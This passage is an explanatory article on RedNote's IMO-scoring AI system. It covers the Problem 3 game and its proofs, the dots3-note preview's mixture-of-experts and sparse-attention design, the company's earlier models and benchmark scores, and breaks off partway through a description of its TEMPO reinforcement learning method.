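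The claim is more convincing for work that no program can mark, including proofs in ordinary prose. If the system is to improve at such work without human experts, an AI model will have to judge it. A model that couldn't tell its good proofs from its bad ones would then have nothing useful to learn from. RedNote's training method TEMPO adjusts a model's weights using the model's own judgement of its chances of success, but the company has not said whether it used verdicts on Olympiad proofs in this way.

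A direct test would be to train a new version of the model on the loop's own verdicts and have outsiders mark its proofs. The outsiders would also need to check whether the new version had become a better critic, because otherwise the next round of training would use the same mistaken verdicts as the first. RedNote doesn't appear to have published such an experiment.

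## The solution to Problem 3

The median score among human contestants on Problem 3 was 0 out of 7, according to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a blog post from a maker of AI coding tools. Five of the six British students scored one point in total, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad results. Even the winning Chinese team lost seven points on it. Russia proposed the problem (IMO, 2026), and press coverage of RedNote's system focused on it.

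### The game

Two players, Liu Bang and Xiang Yu, share a stick of length 1. Liu first marks up to n points on the stick. Xiang then marks up to n more, all in different places, and they cut the stick at every mark. They take turns claiming pieces, Liu first, until none are left, and each wants as much total length as possible. For each positive whole number n, contestants must find the largest length c that Liu can guarantee himself, however Xiang plays.

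The answer in Evan Chen's notes is c = 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). That is 2/3 with one mark each, 4/7 with two and 8/15 with three.

In the claiming stage, both players should always take the longest piece left. If Liu does this, only two pieces have gone before his second turn, so he gets at least the third longest. Only four have gone before his third turn, so he gets at least the fifth longest, and so on. In the same way, Xiang can always get at least the second longest, the fourth longest and so on. Those two totals add up to the whole stick, so neither player can do better against an opponent who does the same, and the result depends on how the stick was marked.

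Take n = 1, and call the stick's length 3 for simplicity. Suppose Liu cuts it into 1 and 2. If Xiang halves the 2, the pieces are 1, 1 and 1, and Liu gets two of them. If Xiang cuts the 2 into 1.5 and 0.5, Liu gets 1.5 + 0.5, which is again 2. Cutting the 1 leaves Xiang with less than 1. Liu therefore always gets at least 2 out of 3.

Other openings are worse for Liu. If he cuts the stick in half, Xiang makes no mark and they get 1.5 each. If he cuts it into 0.5 and 2.5, Xiang halves the longer part and Liu gets 1.75.

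With n = 2, let the stick have length 7 and suppose Liu cuts it into 1, 2 and 4. Xiang now has up to two cuts:

| Xiang's cuts | Pieces, longest first | Liu gets | Xiang gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4, 2, 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 into 2 + 2 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 into 2 + 2, and one 2 into 1 + 1 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 into 3 + 1, and 2 into 1 + 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 into 2.5 + 1.5, and 1 into 0.5 + 0.5 | 2.5, 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

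Xiang does best by making equal pairs, since each player gets one piece of every pair. If Liu had cut the stick into three equal parts, Xiang could have halved one, leaving two equal pairs and a 50–50 split. Lengths of 1, 2 and 4 prevent this kind of matching.

Xiang gets no more than 3 in the table, but he has infinitely many ways to cut. A solution has to prove that none of them gets him more than 3, and that Liu has no better opening than 1, 2 and 4.

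### Why Liu can't do better

Contestants need a strategy for Xiang that works against every opening. Chen's strategy compares groups of segments, where a segment is one of the n + 1 parts that Liu's marks create.

Suppose Liu cuts a stick of length 7 into 3.6, 2.2 and 1.2. The two shorter segments total 3.4, which nearly matches the longest. Xiang cuts the 3.6 into 2.2 and 1.4, so the pieces are 2.2, 2.2, 1.4 and 1.2. Liu gets 3.6 and Xiang gets 3.4, so Liu leads by 0.2, the difference between the longest original segment and the other two combined.

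In general, Xiang picks two groups with no segment in common and lays the segments of each group end to end, forming two rows side by side. He cuts each row wherever the other has a joint, and cuts the longer row where the shorter one ends. Every piece along the overlap then has a partner of equal length. He then halves every segment that lies wholly outside the overlap. If one group is empty, he leaves one segment of the other whole and halves all the rest. At most one piece has no partner, and it is no longer than the difference between the groups' total lengths. The equal pairs cancel, so Liu's lead is at most that difference.

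Xiang has enough cuts for this. If the two groups contain s and t segments, matching them and halving the leftovers takes at most s + t − 1 cuts. The other n + 1 − s − t segments take one cut each, so the total is at most n.

Xiang now needs two groups of segments with nearly equal total length. Liu's n + 1 segments form 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible groups, counting the empty group and the whole stick. Arranged by length, these run from 0 to 1 in 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 steps, so some step is no bigger than 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). Xiang takes the two groups on either side of that step and drops any segments they share, which doesn't change the difference. Liu's lead is then at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), so his share is at most 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

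This also explains why the lengths are powers of two. Segments of 1, 2 and 4 form groups of length 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so Xiang can't find two groups whose lengths differ by less than 1. According to Chen, any opening with other proportions lets Xiang hold Liu to less.

Chen warns in the notes that a popular strategy for Xiang fails. At each step, Xiang takes the two longest pieces and either halves the longest or cuts a piece from it equal to the second longest. He sets the equal pair aside and repeats with what is left. With one or two marks each, the right choices hold Liu to the bound, so trying the smallest cases wouldn't expose the mistake.

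Chen's counterexample is a stick of length 31, which Liu cuts into 12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09. (The notes label this n = 5, but five segments come from four marks.) Xiang needs to keep the lead to at most 1, but none of the 16 possible sequences of choices gets it below 1.01. Comparing groups works better, because 6.42 + 4.34 + 2.09 = 12.85, just 0.05 more than the longest segment. A solution built on the popular strategy would still have the right answer and a plausible method, so a careless verifier could easily accept it.

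### The usual proof that Liu gets his share

It remains to prove that powers of two protect Liu. According to 机器之心, which cites the olympiad medallist Wang Qiantong, human contestants usually turn this into a question about connectivity in a graph, a set of dots with lines between some of them. Chen's notes include a proof of this kind.

His example has n = 3 and a stick of length 15, which Liu cuts into 8, 4, 2 and 1. Xiang cuts the 8 into 4 + 4, the 4 into 2.9 + 1.1 and the 2 into 1.6 + 0.4. From largest to smallest, the pieces are 4, 4, 2.9, 1.6, 1.1, 1 and 0.4. Liu's lead is (4 − 4) + (2.9 − 1.6) + (1.1 − 1) + 0.4 = 1.8. The proof must show that this lead can never fall below 1.

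Draw a dot for each of Liu's four segments, plus a dummy dot of length 0. For each bracket in the sum, draw a line between the segments that the two pieces came from:

- The two 4s both came from the 8, so this line is a loop from the 8 to itself.
- The 2.9 came from the 4 and the 1.6 from the 2, so a line joins those segments.
- The 1.1 came from the 4, and the 1 is a whole segment, so a line joins those as well.
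- The final 0.4 has no partner. It came from the 2, so a line joins the 2 to the dummy.

There are five dots and four lines. With n marks each, there are n + 2 dots and n + 1 lines. A connected cluster that contains a loop has at least as many lines as dots. Since there are fewer lines than dots overall, at least one cluster has no loop. Mathematicians call such a cluster a tree. Here the tree consists of the 4, the 2, the 1 and the dummy.

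The dots of a tree can be coloured black and white so that every line joins a black dot to a white one. Here the 4 and the dummy are black, and the 2 and the 1 are white. The black total minus the white total is 4 + 0 − 2 − 1 = 1. Calculated from the pieces, the same gap is 1.3 + 0.1 − 0.4. Liu's lead adds these same differences with plus signs only, so it must be at least as large as the gap. The totals of two different groups of powers of two always differ by at least 1, so Liu leads by at least 1.

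This proof covers more than the problem requires, because it shows that Liu's lead is at least the smallest difference between two groups for any opening. Xiang's strategy keeps the lead from exceeding that difference, so the proof and the strategy together give the exact result of every opening.

### The system's induction

According to 机器之心, RedNote's system instead chose segments that shrink by a constant factor, then proved by induction that the total length Liu loses stays under one bound wherever Xiang cuts. Induction proves a statement for a first case and then shows that each case implies the next. ITBear's *小红书大模型dots-note-3.0 IMO满分摘金* adds that the system chose its induction statement well, but neither article gives the statement.

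Chen's notes end with a short induction that fits the description. The argument below is his, so RedNote's proof may differ in its details.

Let the stick have length 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, and let Liu cut it into pieces of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ. The claim to prove is that, for every k from 1 to n, Xiang's first k pieces total at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ⁻² + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For n = 3, the limits are 4 for one piece, 6 for two and 7 for three.

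**Base case, k = 1.** Xiang's first piece is the second longest on the table. If it were longer than 2ⁿ⁻¹, Liu's first piece would be too. Only one of Liu's original segments, 2ⁿ, is longer than 2ⁿ⁻¹, so both pieces would have to come from it. But together they would be longer than 2ⁿ, which is impossible.

**Step from k − 1 to k.** Assume that Xiang's first k − 1 pieces are within their limit, and consider the kth.

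- If it is no longer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding it to the earlier total keeps him within the new limit.
- If it is longer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so are all 2k pieces claimed up to that point. They must all come from the k longest segments, 2ⁿ down to 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹, so they total at most 2ⁿ + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹. Each of Xiang's pieces is no longer than the one Liu took just before it, so Xiang has at most half of this total. Half of it is 2ⁿ⁻¹ + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is exactly the limit.

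At k = n the limit is 2ⁿ − 1. Liu gets everything else, which is at least 2ⁿ, as required.

The table below checks the limits against two ways of cutting 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first is Chen's example again. In the second, Xiang cuts only the 8, into 3, 2.5 and 2.5.

| Xiang's pieces so far | Limit | Total with pieces 4, 4, 2.9, 1.6, 1.1, 1, 0.4 | Total with pieces 4, 3, 2.5, 2.5, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
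| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The second way of cutting shows why the step needs two cases. Xiang's second piece is 2.5, and adding it to the earlier limit of 4 gives 6.5, so addition alone doesn't prove the new limit of 6. The other case works because the first four pieces all come from the 8 and the 4, which total 12, so Xiang has at most 6. A proof that only added the next piece would leave out the main idea.

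A careless script could also omit the reason the induction can stop at n. The two players make at most 2n cuts, so there are at most 2n + 1 pieces and Xiang claims at most n of them. If he could make two cuts when n = 1, he could turn segments of 1 and 2 into 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and take half the stick. A proof that never uses the limit on his cuts must therefore have a gap.

The induction alone would not be a full solution, because it proves only that Liu can get his share. The graders gave RedNote's proof 7 points, so it must also have contained a strategy for Xiang, which the reports don't describe. Two members of the Chinese team scored 3 and 4 on this problem, according to the IMO, so incomplete solutions could earn substantial credit.

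### What readers thought of it

Two gold medallists of the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad gave the most detailed praise. 网易 quotes Liu Hanzuo, who won gold twice, calling the proof correct, compact and natural, and among the more elegant even by the standards of IMO solutions. Wang Qiantong thought the usual solution was already clever, but said the system started with the hardest and most essential part of the problem. He said every step seems natural afterwards, but few human contestants would have thought of starting there.

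Both opinions appeared on 22 July in coverage of RedNote's announcement. The article doesn't explain how the two men came to read the proof or whether RedNote approached them, so readers can't treat them as independent reviewers, though they may well be right. 机器之心 also mentions favourable comments from software developers and from Adina Yakup of the AI company Hugging Face, but these concern how the system worked, not the mathematics.

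Apart from the IMO's marks, no independent review of the six proofs, favourable or critical, seems to have appeared.

Wang's judgement is also partly a matter of taste. If the system's induction resembles Chen's, it is short and needs no graph, but it works only for powers of two, whereas the graph argument works for any opening. Chen calls the general statement the "correct" one and the short induction "tricky". A mathematician who values brevity would probably prefer the induction, though the graph might appeal more to someone who wants to understand why the answer is true.

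The induction doesn't obviously deal with the hardest part, either. The failed strategy that Chen describes as common is for Xiang, which suggests that many people got stuck on that half of the problem.

### How original was the proof?

Some of what the press presented as the system's invention was unavoidable. Every correct solution has to include lengths that shrink by a constant factor, because Liu has no other best opening. Any originality lies in how the system proved that these lengths work.

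Induction is one of the first proof techniques that olympiad students learn, so the creative step would be finding the right statement to prove. Bounding Xiang's total after every piece, instead of only at the end, is a good idea but not an obvious one. It appears in Chen's notes, which draw on his own work, the organisers' solutions and those of other solvers. The notes are dated 17 July, five days before RedNote's score made the news, so if RedNote's proof is similar, it was unusual but not new.

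That date also weakens the case for treating an unusual proof as evidence against copying, because a similar argument was online two days after the students sat Problem 3, possibly before the AI teams' deadline. The reports contain no sign that the system copied, though.

The proof is still more informative than most AI solutions from 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* looked for signs of creativity in that year's problems and found none in the five easier ones, which had "a bit of a 'just do what's obvious' style". Google's and OpenAI's models solved only those five. A perfect score in 2026 required fully solving a problem on which the typical contestant scored zero.

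One proof is little evidence of how often the system finds such ideas. 网易 writes of unconventional solutions to "some" of the problems, but Problem 3 is the only example the reports describe. A short induction is easier to check than a long argument about graphs, so the harness may have selected it even if most of the drafts used the usual method. RedNote could settle this by publishing the drafts.

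The proof may also be ordinary for a language model, even if it would be unusual for a person. Cline has posted eight other models' solutions to the same problems, including one that its AI graders marked as perfect. If several of those models also used induction on Problem 3, the choice would probably reflect a tendency common to language models rather than an insight specific to RedNote's model.

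## The dots3-note model and RedNote's earlier models

RedNote has not published the language model that wrote its Olympiad proofs or the harness it ran in, so the public cannot download the system that scored 42. On 14 August 2026 RedNote published the weights of a closely related model, dots3-note preview. The two models have different weights, though some articles have treated them as the same model.

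### Which model is which

According to Richard Chen, RedNote's dots3 family consists of note and two larger models, jazz and aria, which have different uses and running costs. The contest entry (dots-note-3.0) and the model published in August (dots3-note preview) are both versions of note.

The contest system used a *branch* of dots3-note preview, as van Weelie points out in correcting articles that credited the published model with the 42 points. A branch shares an ancestor with another model but has had some separate training. RedNote hasn't said when the two versions split or how it trained each one afterwards. The branch might differ from the preview by a few days of general training, or by months of training in writing and criticising proofs.

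Press coverage has sometimes conflated these models. 字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026) correctly describes the July entrant as a model from the same series, but its headline says that the world's first AI with full marks at the IMO is now working out how to help people renovate their homes and hold weddings.

In July RedNote said it would open-source dots-note-3.0 "in the near future", according to Richard Chen. If the preview was meant to fulfil that promise, it did so only in part. By early December 2026 there was no sign of the contest branch, jazz or aria. The full technical report, which van Weelie says RedNote promised within a week of the August launch, doesn't seem to have appeared either.

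An outsider could still run the preview in a published harness, such as NVIDIA's, and have mathematicians mark the results. Problems from a later Olympiad would make a better test than the 2026 ones, because RedNote released the preview 29 days after the second exam, when solutions were already online and could have entered its training data. Even then, a low score would not cast much doubt on the 42 points, since both the weights and the harness would be different.

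RedNote has described the preview's design in some detail. The contest branch probably has the same design, because changing the number or size of a model's layers usually means repeating much of its training.

### How 280 billion parameters become 16 billion

According to dots studio's model card, the preview has 280 billion parameters, or individual weights, but only 16 billion of them are active for any one token. A *mixture of experts* design makes this possible.

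Each token passes through 46 layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In an ordinary model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. In 45 of the preview's layers, that network consists of 257 smaller ones, called experts. One shared expert processes every token. A small component called a router scores the other 256 for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores.

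The router and the experts develop together in training, and nobody assigns an expert to a subject such as geometry or number theory. The name "expert" can mislead, because any division of labour that results may not match subjects a person would recognise.

The card gives enough dimensions to check the total. The model represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers. Each expert uses two grids of parameters to turn this list into two lists of 1,536 numbers. It then combines the two lists and uses a third grid to turn the result back into 5,120 numbers. One expert therefore has 3 × 5,120 × 1,536 parameters, or about 23.6 million. The model has 257 experts in each of 45 layers, or 11,565 experts with about 273 billion parameters in total. Each token uses nine experts per layer, which together have about 9.6 billion parameters across the 45 layers.

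| Part of the language model | Parameters in total (billions) | Active for each token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 272.9 | 9.6 |
| Feed-forward network of the one ordinary layer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tables that convert tokens to numbers and back | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Remainder, mostly attention | about 5 | about 5 |
| Figure on the model card | 280 | 16 |

The third row assumes the model has separate input and output tables for its 152,000 kinds of token. The fourth row is the card's figure minus the first three rows. Attention works on every token, so its parameters should add about the same amount to both columns, and they do. The published dimensions therefore fit the published totals.

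vLLM's *dots-studio/dots3-note-prev*, a guide to running the model with the open-source program vLLM, has slightly larger figures of 288 billion in total and 17 billion active. The reason seems to be that the preview also accepts images, video and audio. It has a 7-billion-parameter encoder for vision and a 0.8-billion-parameter one for sound, which convert those inputs into a form the language model can use. Adding them to 280 gives about 288. The size of the download agrees: the full-precision weights take up 576.9 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is 288 billion parameters. The Olympiad problems came as text, so the contest system had no need for either encoder.

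For a harness, the main benefit of this design is that generating text takes less computation. The computation for each token depends mostly on the active parameters, so the preview needs only a little more than an ordinary model with 16 billion parameters. An ordinary model with 280 billion parameters would need over 17 times as much as the 16-billion-parameter model. The harness writes many drafts and reads each one, possibly several times, and the saving applies to every token it writes or reads.

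The design saves much less memory, because the model may use any of the 256 experts for the next token and a computer has to keep all of them ready. vLLM's guide specifies eight graphics processors with at least 80 gigabytes of memory each, even for a compressed version with about one byte per parameter. 字母榜 calls the preview very small and light, which is fair in comparison with models that have trillions of parameters.

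The preview also generates text faster by using an extra layer with 1.13 billion parameters to predict the next few tokens. The main model checks these predictions together, which takes less time than producing the tokens one by one, and keeps those before the first one it rejects. According to dots studio, this can cut the time per token by more than half. It doesn't make proofs more accurate, because the main model checks only whether the predictions match what it would have written.

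### Attention over long inputs

The preview has a context length of 524,288 tokens (listed on the model card as 512K). This is the most it can process at once, including the instructions, any documents and its own working so far. Long inputs take a lot of computation because of attention. In full attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one and combines information from them according to their relevance. Doubling the input length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

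None of the preview's 46 layers normally applies attention to all the earlier tokens. Thirty-three use *sliding-window attention*, in which each token draws only on a fixed number of the tokens just before it. The model card does not give the width of the window. The other 13 use DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). A small component called an indexer quickly scores all the earlier tokens, and the layer then applies attention to the 2,048 with the highest scores.

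Suppose the model is generating a token after 200,000 tokens of context. Full attention in all 46 layers would require 46 × 200,000 = 9.2 million comparisons. In the preview, the 13 sparse layers require 13 × 2,048, or about 27,000. If the sliding window is 1,000 tokens wide (an invented figure), the other 33 layers require 33,000. The total is about 60,000 comparisons, roughly 150 times fewer than with full attention. The actual reduction in work is smaller because the indexers must also compute 2.6 million scores, although each score takes far less work than a full comparison.

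Attention also takes up memory, because each layer stores numbers for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. A sliding-window layer can discard these numbers once the token has left the window, but a sparse layer has to keep them all because the indexer might select any token later. SGLang, another open-source program for running language models, by default reserves room in the sliding-window layers for only 3 per cent as many tokens as in the others. If every layer stored the same amount per token, the stored numbers would take up about 30 per cent of the memory they would need without sliding windows. This figure is rough because the two kinds of layer differ in shape. The model also uses multi-head latent attention, another DeepSeek technique, which stores a compressed version of the numbers.

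The two types of attention suit different parts of a proof. Most lines follow from the few before them, which a sliding window covers, but some depend on something much further back. For example, the last step of the induction for Problem 3 relies on a limit on the number of pieces, which comes from counting the players' cuts. If the count is thousands of tokens away, a sparse layer can still retrieve it directly. The sliding-window layers can pass it along only in stages, each carrying it at most one window further.

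Sparse attention can also cause a layer to miss a crucial condition if the indexer ranks it below 2,048 other tokens. Other layers may compensate, but if they don't, a verifier could accept a proof that violates the condition. How often this happens on mathematical text doesn't seem to be known.

Many finished Olympiad proofs would fit within 2,048 tokens or a little more, so a long context is more useful for the work that comes before the final proof. If the harness gives the model eight drafts of 5,000 tokens in the Refine step, each with eight criticisms of 1,000 tokens, the input is 104,000 tokens, about a fifth of the preview's context limit. RedNote's first open model had a limit of 32,768 tokens, enough for two of those drafts with their criticisms.

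RedNote probably chose the design for long practical tasks, however, rather than for proofs. According to van Weelie, it presents the preview as a model for such tasks, which accumulate search results, files and records of earlier actions. NVIDIA's system reached gold-medal level by revising each proof separately, so a harness can do this without putting many drafts into one input. It is unknown how much text RedNote's harness gave the model at a time.

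### From dots.llm1 to dots.tts

RedNote began publishing models about a year before the Olympiad. It founded hi lab, short for "humane intelligence lab", in early 2025, according to *小红书将内部AI一级部门Dots与公司核心infra团队打通* (陈, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. In April 2026 it created a larger AI department called Dots, which combined model research with the computing systems behind it. RedNote therefore released the earlier models under the name hi lab and dots3 under the name dots studio.

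RedNote's first open model was dots.llm1, a general-purpose chat model for text, released in June 2025. It was a mixture of experts with 142 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active for each token. RedNote trained it on 11.2 trillion tokens "without synthetic data" (text written by other models), according to its model page, as quoted in *chinese social media platform rednote releases open source ai model*. RedNote said that after this training it performed about as well as Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model that uses all of its 72 billion parameters for every token.

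The number of tokens and the absence of synthetic data don't identify the texts dots.llm1 was trained on. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open such releases are, found the weights available but no training code or documentation of the data. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how much mathematics the training data contained, or how many proofs.

RedNote then released two models for images in the summer of 2025. The smaller, dots.ocr, turns pictures of documents into text, including tables and formulas. It combines a vision encoder with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters. Because it writes formulas in LaTeX, it could be used to convert scanned mathematics books into training material, but it is unknown whether RedNote did this for dots3.

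The larger, dots.vlm1, answers questions about images. RedNote trained a vision encoder with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch and joined it to DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter language model that DeepSeek had already published. The combined model was so large that hi lab, which published its models under the name rednote-hilab, included instructions for running it across several machines. Most of dots.vlm1's mathematical ability would have come from DeepSeek-V3's training.

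In June 2026, a month before the Olympiad, RedNote released dots.tts, a text-to-speech model developed with the X-LANCE Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) credits both teams with the design, training and evaluation. Dots.tts has no obvious connection to the contest system, and the dots3-note preview accepts speech as input but produces only text.

Of these four, only dots.llm1 is a plausible forerunner of the contest model, because it was the only general language model RedNote had trained itself.

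### What changed between dots.llm1 and dots3

| | dots.llm1 | dots3-note preview |
|---|---|---|
| Release | June 2025 | August 2026 |
| Parameters, total and active | 142 billion, 14 billion | 280 billion, 16 billion |
| Layers | 62 | 46 |
| Routed experts per layer | 128, of which 6 process each token | 256, of which 8 process each token |
| Shared experts per layer | 2 | 1 |
| Attention | full in every layer | 13 sparse layers, 33 sliding-window |
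| Context length | 32,768 tokens | 524,288 tokens |
| Input | text | text, images, video, audio |
| Amount of training text | 11.2 trillion tokens | undocumented |
| Contents of the training text | undocumented | undocumented |
| Training after the initial stage | imitation of example answers | includes reinforcement learning; full recipe undocumented |
| Licence | MIT | Apache 2.0 |

Like dots.llm1, the preview uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. It has nearly twice as many parameters in total, but the number active for each token rose by only a seventh, so the share in use fell from about a tenth to less than 6 per cent. Both models' licences let anyone use and modify the weights, including commercially.

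The same calculation works for the older model, dots.llm1, which represented each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and had 130 experts of width 1,408 in each of 61 layers. Its experts held 61 × 130 × 3 × 4,096 × 1,408 parameters, or about 137 billion of the model's 142 billion. The dots3 preview uses lists of 5,120 numbers, so its weight matrices have different shapes. RedNote therefore could not simply have continued training dots.llm1 to get dots3, and most likely trained dots3 from scratch.

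Much of the new design resembles DeepSeek's. DeepSeek-V3 also has 256 routed experts and one shared expert per layer, uses eight routed experts per token, and has an extra layer for predicting tokens ahead. The compressed storage and sparse attention come from DeepSeek as well. RedNote's engineers knew the design because they had worked closely with DeepSeek-V3 when building dots.vlm1. The similar design doesn't mean that dots3 contains DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek-V3 represents each token with 7,168 numbers, so its weights would not fit into the smaller model without substantial changes.

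The longer context may have mattered more for the Olympiad than the extra parameters. Reasoning for tens of thousands of tokens before answering would exceed dots.llm1's context window. But a model also has to learn to use a longer context, and the change in training was probably more important for that.

RedNote made dots.llm1 into a chat model through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. It did not use reinforcement learning, in which a model's own attempts are scored and the scores guide its training. By 2026 RedNote was using reinforcement learning, including TEMPO, its method for tasks that take many hours. It has not said what else the training of dots3 involved, or whether the contest branch had additional training.

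None of the earlier models appears to have been aimed at proofs. RedNote tested dots.llm1 on mathematics, but with problems from collections such as MATH and AIME, whose final answers a program can check. The other three models were for documents, images and speech. The list of uses that dots studio gives for the preview doesn't mention proofs by name either. The closest item is "mathematical and logical reasoning", listed alongside coding, tool use and understanding charts.

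RedNote therefore went from a chat model with no reinforcement learning to a perfect Olympiad score in about 13 months, with no published work on proofs in between. The ability may have come mainly from general training in reasoning, which the harness then exploited. Alternatively, RedNote may have trained the branch specially for proofs and not published the details. NVIDIA's results suggest that such training helps, at least with checking proofs. The promised technical report might show which explanation is right, if it covers the branch as well as the preview.

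Mathematics does not seem to be RedNote's main interest. In October 2026 the company merged the Dots department with its core infrastructure team and told staff in a letter that combining models with products mattered more than raw capability or computing power. According to 陈, "product" and "user" were the most frequent words in the letter. In the same letter, RedNote left long-term research to hi lab.

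### How the preview does on other tests

Van Weelie summarises the scores that RedNote published with the preview. The rivals in the table below include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2.

| Test | Task | dots3-note preview | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | infer the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples | 81.4 | Claude Opus 4.8: 72.1; Kimi K3: 60.4; GLM 5.2: 22.8 |
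| ARC-AGI-3 | work out how an unfamiliar game works by playing it | 6.9 | Claude Opus 4.8: 1.5; GPT-5.5: 0.4 |
| IFBench | follow precise instructions about an answer | 80.4 | Claude Opus 4.8: 62.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | complete tasks by typing commands to a computer | 75.1 | Kimi K3: 88.3; GLM 5.2: 81 |
| SWE-bench Pro | make changes to real software projects | 61 | Claude Opus 4.8: 69.2 |
| Toolathlon Verified | complete long tasks with many different tools | 55.6 | Kimi K3: 76.5 |

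The preview leads on puzzles and following instructions but trails on programming and tool use. The model card from dots studio lists a score of 78.4 on SWE-bench Verified, an easier software test. The preview's weakest result relative to a rival is on Toolathlon, where it is 21 points behind Kimi K3. This is awkward because long tasks with many tools are close to what RedNote says the model is for.

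Companies usually choose which tests and rivals to publish, so the wins probably give too favourable a picture. Van Weelie notes that about half of the rivals' scores in RedNote's table have an asterisk that is not explained in the announcement. The asterisks might mark scores that RedNote measured itself, or ones it copied from the other companies. Those can differ by several points because each company uses its own harness. The table also omits GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two models that 字母榜 named on launch day as examples of much larger systems.

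Of the six results, the strong one on ARC-AGI-2 is the closest to Olympiad work, since both reward finding a hidden pattern in a new problem. But an ARC solver only has to apply the rule it finds, not prove it, and a program can mark the answer by comparing two grids.

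## TEMPO, RedNote's training method for long tasks

RedNote announced TEMPO, a reinforcement learning method, together with dots3-note preview in August 2026. No published source shows that RedNote used TEMPO to train the branch that took the Olympiad test, so it is unknown whether the method contributed to the 42 points.

字母榜 comes closest to linking TEMPO to the Olympiad score. After describing TEMPO, it says the approach is already showing results and gives the score as its example. But it describes the model checking its own proofs with tools during the contest, which a model can do regardless of its training method. According to 机器之心, the dots team also classes Olympiad problems as short tasks with checkable results, whereas TEMPO is for long tasks. Still, training a model to judge its own progress could have made it better at judging its own proofs.

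### Long tasks with one reward at the end

RedNote's benchmark VibeLifeBench shows the kind of work TEMPO is meant for. It has 200 simulated everyday tasks in ten areas, including travel, renovation, job-hunting, renting and lawsuits. 机器之心 reports that a typical task covers 29 days of simulated time, and the longest about 111. The model uses 288 tool interfaces to reach 22 simulated services, such as email, calendars and shops. As it works, scripted events such as a new message from the user or a changed booking alter the situation. There are 7,453 of these events, or about 37 per task. The benchmark grades the model on more than 12,000 criteria. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), the paper introducing the benchmark, argues that earlier tests concentrated on office work and coding, and mostly set isolated tasks.

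Reinforcement learning is difficult on work like this. According to van Weelie's summary of dots studio's argument, a single attempt at a long task can take more than ten hours, and one reward at the end gives too little information to show which steps helped. If a model spends ten hours planning a renovation and the result goes over budget, the final mark is the same whether the mistake was a misread floor plan in the first hour or an expensive tile in the ninth. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

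### How GRPO compares whole attempts

RedNote compared TEMPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The *policy* is the model's way of acting, meaning the probabilities it gives to each possible output in each situation. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

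The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. Training then makes the outputs in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model tries a task eight times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. Basic GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so wasted hours in the successful attempt get +2.65 and a good idea in a failed attempt gets −0.38.

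Over many attempts, these errors tend to average out, because good steps appear more often in successful attempts. This works well when an attempt takes a minute and the model can make thousands of them. Eight attempts of ten hours each take 80 hours of running time, although the company can run them in parallel.

Hard tasks make this worse. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the group provides no signal. With a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt, that happens to about 85 per cent of groups. *TIGPO* (2026) describes both this problem and that of a single success dominating its group. It proposes comparing new attempts with the model's earlier attempts at the same task, which gives a larger group but still requires finished attempts.

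### Macro-steps and a critic

TEMPO stands for "Test-time-scaled Value Estimation with Macro-step Policy Optimization". It divides a task into *macro-steps*, each containing several rounds of interaction with the environment. After each macro-step, the same model switches from actor to critic and estimates the *expected remaining return*, which is the total reward expected from that point on. RedNote can use this estimate to update the policy before the task ends.

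Methods that combine an acting model with a critic are much older than TEMPO, and go by the name *actor-critic*. The general formula for one macro-step is:

advantage = reward during the macro-step + estimated value after it − estimated value before it

A macro-step gets a positive advantage if it leaves the model in a better position than the critic predicted. Neither van Weelie nor 字母榜 gives RedNote's own formula, which might differ. Many versions count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, and some combine the estimates from several consecutive steps.

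In a made-up example, a model is playing an unfamiliar game that gives one point per level, and the critic predicts two points at the start.

| Macro-step | Reward | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Works out that red tiles open doors | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| 2. Clears a level | 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 3. Wastes moves on a wrong theory | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
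| 4. Clears another level, then runs out of moves | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

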